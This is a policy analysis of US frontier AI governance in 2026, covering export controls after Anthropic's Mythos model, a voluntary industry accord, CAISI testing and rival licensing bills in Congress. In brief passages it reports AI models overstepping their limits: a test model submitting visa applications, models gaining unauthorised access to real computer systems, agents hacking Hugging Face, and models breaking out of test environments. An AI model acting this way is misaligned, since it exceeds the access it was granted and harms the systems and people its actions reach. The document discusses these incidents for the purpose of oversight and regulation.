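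| What will the public hear? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to report |

Some secrecy is justified, since a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But under export rules, the government for decades told companies which encryption key lengths and processor speeds required a licence, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public measure of computation or capability that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review.

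Unpublished requirements make planning difficult and favouritism hard to detect. If officials held up Alder's model, the company wouldn't know whether to strengthen its filter, restrict its customers or hire a lobbyist. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's, or blocking one company while clearing a rival in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't tell whether they were without seeing published reasons.

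Drug officials in 1938 had less freedom because the law limited their grounds for refusing an application. Their science was primitive by modern standards, but companies knew what they had to submit and when to expect an answer.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government's next step was a milder, voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord said that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

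Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes legislation. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that an accord like this could weaken demand for tougher rules.

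On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws 2026). In 1934 William O. Douglas proposed similar industry bodies for new securities, though he wanted them to be able to reject a security.

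The task force also asked for disclosure. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications. California's law would probably not have required this to be reported, since nobody was hurt. The federal government began building a reporting system four months after it first took models off the market, whereas supporters of disclosure as a first step recommend the reverse order.

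On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for the accord's promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

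The companies' plans will include biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), so the accord covers some dangers that the June order left out. Auditors also have to do more under the accord than Illinois requires, because they have to judge whether a company's controls work. But the companies have agreed only on a date for hiring the auditors, not on one for finishing an audit, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that broke its promises.

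### Where the government learned to test models

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later turned the institute into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

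CAISI also learned from working with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, including for hacking and biological abilities. The NSA brought hacking expertise from decades of intelligence work.

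Disclosure laws seem to have contributed very little to federal control of model releases. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order still covered no model in August 2024, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's law took effect a year later, and there is no public evidence that federal testers used the reports state offices receive under it. Officials learned about Mythos's abilities because Anthropic announced them, and AI companies were publishing test results before any state required them to.

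CAISI's staff gained their skill by running models, much as drug reviewers gained theirs by judging applications. This gives some support to the idea that a government can build expertise before it licenses anything. But that expertise came from access to the models, which the state disclosure laws don't require. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first voluntary agreements left out some developers and did not make the test results public.

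Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, so the public may now be learning less about them even as the government learns more. NSA staff can learn from classified results, but most legislators will not be able to use them to write a threshold into law.

### Whether evidence could have come first

Supporters of starting with disclosure rules can cite the summer of 2026 as an example of a government restricting products before working out its requirements. Customers lost access to two models for nineteen days, and a secret list determined who could use the next ones. The episode fits less well with the supporters' warning that early rules become hard to change, because officials lifted these restrictions within weeks. The lack of formal rules made the process both flexible and arbitrary.

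People who want licensing sooner can reply that the government had no time for a disclosure stage. The export controls came about two months after the Mythos announcement, while the earlier worked example allowed three years for disclosure. Evidence can also go out of date while legislators wait. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI progress had helped make the proposals in an earlier House task force report "obsolete".

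More disclosure might not have helped much in June. Officials already knew that Mythos was dangerous, but they had no standard for deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Company reports could have informed such a standard only if developers had tested their safeguards in comparable ways. Officials also lacked a fair procedure. Congress could have created one in 2025 without special knowledge of AI by setting a maximum review period, requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal, and it could have left the technical standard to officials. The tests under such a licensing law would have been crude, but the system the government improvised without one also used crude tests.

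Conner wants Congress to do roughly this. He would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. De Mooy would also end the review programme, or require Congress to renew it, if officials repeatedly failed to report on their work. That trigger would put pressure on the regulator, while most triggers in disclosure laws and proposals apply to companies.

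Whether the voluntary system will turn into law is uncertain. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a Federation of American Scientists article, compares two earlier attempts:

- **The Cybersecurity Framework** began as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2017 a presidential order made federal agencies use it, and the White House budget office could cut the technology budgets of those that did so poorly. Several states later gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over stolen data.
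- **The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights** began as a set of voluntary principles in 2012. The Obama administration drafted a bill to make them enforceable in 2015, but industry called it too strict, advocates called it too weak, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government could impose the cybersecurity rules on its own agencies and contractors, but it had no similar leverage over companies that collected consumers' data. AI developers want federal contracts, so Liu thinks rules for them could develop as the cybersecurity rules did. That may not result in licensing, though, since the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure companies. As a buyer, the government can refuse to use an unsafe model, but it can't stop the developer from selling it to everyone else. A general power over releases would still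 need an act of Congress, and one of the bills introduced in 2026 would create that power.

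## Bills in Congress and Anthropic's move from disclosure to approval

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 as an interim step. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time for binding tests and a government power to block releases. By early December members of Congress had proposed several bills that would grant such a power, and one would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

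### Anthropic's case for disclosure

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a disclosure law for only the largest developers, perhaps those with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A covered company would publish its plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that it was following the plan, and summarise its tests whenever it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it.

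Anthropic expected agreement on safety standards and thorough tests to take "months to years". It thought rigid official standards would do harm in the meantime because testing methods went out of date within months. Disclosure could help policymakers decide "if further regulation is warranted", but Anthropic did not name a date or finding that would settle that question.

### The call for binding tests

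In June 2026, Amodei looked back on this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argued that a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main danger. In his view, transparency was the right approach "at that time", and what it revealed could later help legislators target the worst risks.

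Amodei also gave a more political reason. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on disclosure and similar measures partly because these "felt like all that was possible". People who ask for disclosure for this reason are mainly assuming that a licensing requirement can't pass yet. They don't have to believe that officials will learn much from disclosure.

By June he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration:

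- A qualified third party would test every model above a computation threshold for its ability to hack, help make biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that speeds up the other dangers.
- The government could block or deter the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and report incidents promptly.

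The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei did not say in the essay what would happen if officials failed to decide, so the plan could work as licensing or as notification with a power to object.

### Where the evidence came from

Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become strategically important to nations, and he expected biological risks to follow.

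California's disclosure law had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced Mythos, so it may have required the company to publish some of what it said about the model. However, Amodei did not attribute any of the evidence to the law, and Anthropic had voluntarily published test results for earlier models. Disclosure laws came before the call for stricter rules, as supporters of disclosure recommend, and that call came eleven months after Anthropic's proposal. But the laws seem to have contributed very little to Anthropic's change of mind.

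On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. California's reporting rule did not cover another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. When Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, helped launch one of the new federal bills in November, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

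Supporters of mandatory disclosure can reply that other companies might have kept quiet about a model like Mythos. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that legislators need a disclosure law before they can write stricter rules.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill was weaker than Amodei's essay in two important respects.

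The essay had suggested private testers whom the government would authorise and inspect. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

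The draft also made it hard to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above the thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

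Amodei had compared models to aircraft, but an aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe before selling it. Under the draft, the government would have had to prove that a model was dangerous, much as the EPA had to with asbestos. Suppose officials read Alder's biology result and learned that nobody outside the company had tested its filter. They would have good reason to worry but no proof of an imminent disaster, so Alder could probably release the model on 1 June.

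Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But it did not let officials decide what counted as a safe model, even after years of evaluations. Congress would have had to pass another law before officials could use the results to do so.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic planned to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

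### The November essay and the charge of regulatory capture

A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would go further than Amodei's June proposal. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, whereas in June Amodei had asked for power over deployment only.

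His reason was again AI's capabilities and how fast they were improving. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces much of that month's alarm to a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development work, followed by similar evidence from OpenAI. Officials could not have learned this from California's public transparency reports, which cover models at release, though the confidential summaries of risks from internal use might have contained some of it.

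David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual worry is that a large company asks for rules it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it could pay for evaluators much more easily than a start-up. But the waiting period would mostly slow companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

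The leaked bill is better evidence for the charge. It would have let developers shop for lenient evaluators and made the government's power to block a model hard to use. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its concern for safety. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

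The June export controls gave Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's decisions, but it could have asked for that without also asking for evaluators who certify themselves. Legislators who rely on a company to tell them when disclosure rules are no longer enough should expect it to have strong views on what should follow them.

### The Great American AI Act

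Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in Washington's discussion of AI to the Mythos announcement. In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Obernolte's office, quotes Trahan inviting comments from workers, researchers and the public.

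The draft combined rules for frontier developers with measures on subjects such as fraud, AI education and data centres' energy use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as in the state laws for large developers. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by CAISI, would carry out audits. Developers would have to report potential hazards the auditors found or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

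The draft's most controversial part was its three-year ban on state laws about AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

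### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier AI as a separate bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number, H.R. 9925, and reports five original cosponsors. The bill divides developers into tiers, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

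| Developer | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by each release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
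| Very large frontier | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a verification organisation to assess its risks continuously |

The tiers depend on a company's spending and revenue over the previous 36 months. If Alder had revenue of $600 million and had spent $1 billion on AI development, it would be in the middle tier. An auditor would check whether it had complied with the law, but no verification organisation would have to assess its biology filter.

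The bill fixes one of the main defects in the state laws. According to the summary, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so is unauthorised access to a model's weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day are also much higher than California's.

The July bill added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and how the developer could get it lifted. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would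 have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

This would address many of the complaints about the secret and improvised reviews of 2026. Emergency orders would also be the only lawful way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so the government could not use export controls for that purpose.

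But the power to stop a model is only for emergencies, and releases would still go ahead if officials did nothing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the July bill, describes it as still mainly about giving the government visibility. An emergency order against Alder would be hardly easier to justify than under Anthropic's draft, because the danger would again have to be imminent. The Secretary could act before going to court, though, which could save weeks.

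### Who should verify the developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The summary defines this as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgement goes well beyond the compliance audit in Illinois.

Assessors could disagree widely under this definition. Suppose, with invented figures, that they all expect a model to save 1,000 lives through medical research but fear that it could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. An assessor who puts the chance of the epidemic at 1 in 10,000 expects 100 deaths and approves of the safeguards, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 expects 10,000 deaths and does not. Nobody yet has a reliable way to choose between the two estimates.

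Supporters think private bodies can adapt faster than officials. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a group that backs the approach. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real outcomes. Ball's 2025 proposal for private certification relied on similar bodies, but let developers choose whether to take part.

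Competition could also reward leniency, as Bullock warned about Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by requiring the government to license and oversee the verification organisations, and GAO to report to Congress every year on whether they are independent of the industry. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, counts only about five frontier developers. With so few, a verification organisation that upset one client could lose about a fifth of its potential customers. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would first need to be recruited and trained.

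An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary describes no comparable step for cases where a developer's safeguards are inadequate but its model poses no imminent danger, which are probably more common.

### The bills of November and December

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision added recursive self-improvement as a kind of catastrophic risk and allowed states to pass stronger laws. Obernolte did not formally join the revised version, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

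On the same day, Jacobs and Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", and Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before deploying their systems widely. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

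Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill would go further and create a licensing system.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

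| Proposal | Stage by 4 December 2026 | Who assesses the models | How the government could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Licensed verification organisations | No emergency power | Bars state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced in the House | Licensed verification organisations, for the largest developers | Temporary emergency orders | Displaces rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
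| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order | Displaces frontier AI laws and bars states from suspending models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released, November | Verification organisations | A power to block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
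| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Verification organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |

If officials never answered Alder's application, only the MONITOR Act would clearly keep its model off the market. But Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall. It would require models to meet official safety standards and have government evaluators test them before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

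Internal use matters because a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins during tests in 2026.

### Which bills build on what they reveal

Most of these bills would create disclosure duties and a power to block models at the same time, rather than requiring disclosure first to learn whether stronger rules are necessary. This makes them more like the 1938 drug law than the 1906 labelling law.

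The July FRONTIER Act connects disclosure to later duties through its rulemaking powers. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verification organisations, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. If developers' reports showed that some biology tests were much better than others, officials might be able to make the better ones compulsory without another vote in Congress, but they still could not require approval before release.

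The summary mentions no consequence for missing the 180-day deadline, unlike the 1990 air pollution law, which set one. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover it, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

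The SAFE AI Act relies more on dates. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay is seven months longer than Anthropic took to go from proposing disclosure to saying it was no longer enough.

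CAISI would need some of the 18 months to write standards and hire evaluators. During that time, the emergency power could cover the worst cases, but only if officials found out about them.

### Displacing state law too early

The Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of OpenAI's framework applies to these bills too. The Institute warned that a federal check on releases would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

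Congress could displace state laws on the day a bill passed, but some of the federal protections would begin only after officials had written rules, hired staff and found suitable tests. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies could have federal reporting duties straight away, but verification organisations couldn't get licences until the licensing rules existed. If those rules were as late as the EPA's standards under the 1990 air law, Illinois's audits, which are due to start in 2028, could disappear years before anyone was ready to do the new risk assessments.

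In the meantime, states could do little to fill the gap. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules like the third-party oversight that Governor Newsom proposed in November. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argued that a law displacing so many state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. A temporary gap can become permanent. Congress displaced state merit review of many securities in 1996 and never created a federal equivalent.

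Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. This is a reasonable aim, but the differences are small so far, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties. Congress could get much of the benefit without leaving a gap in regulation by displacing each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty was in force.

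Opinion in Congress on preempting state AI laws shifted quickly after the June draft. Policy Gradients notes that the July bill narrowed preemption to new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, and generally preserved state authority over how people deploy and use AI. By December, none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

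### Prospects

None of the bills had become law by 4 December. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It could have been the July FRONTIER Act or a bill that John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was reportedly preparing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, though the two seemed far from a deal. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much technology law, also supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

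Of the three newest proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and just one of them was a Republican. Democrats won control of both houses in November, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027 and have to be reintroduced.
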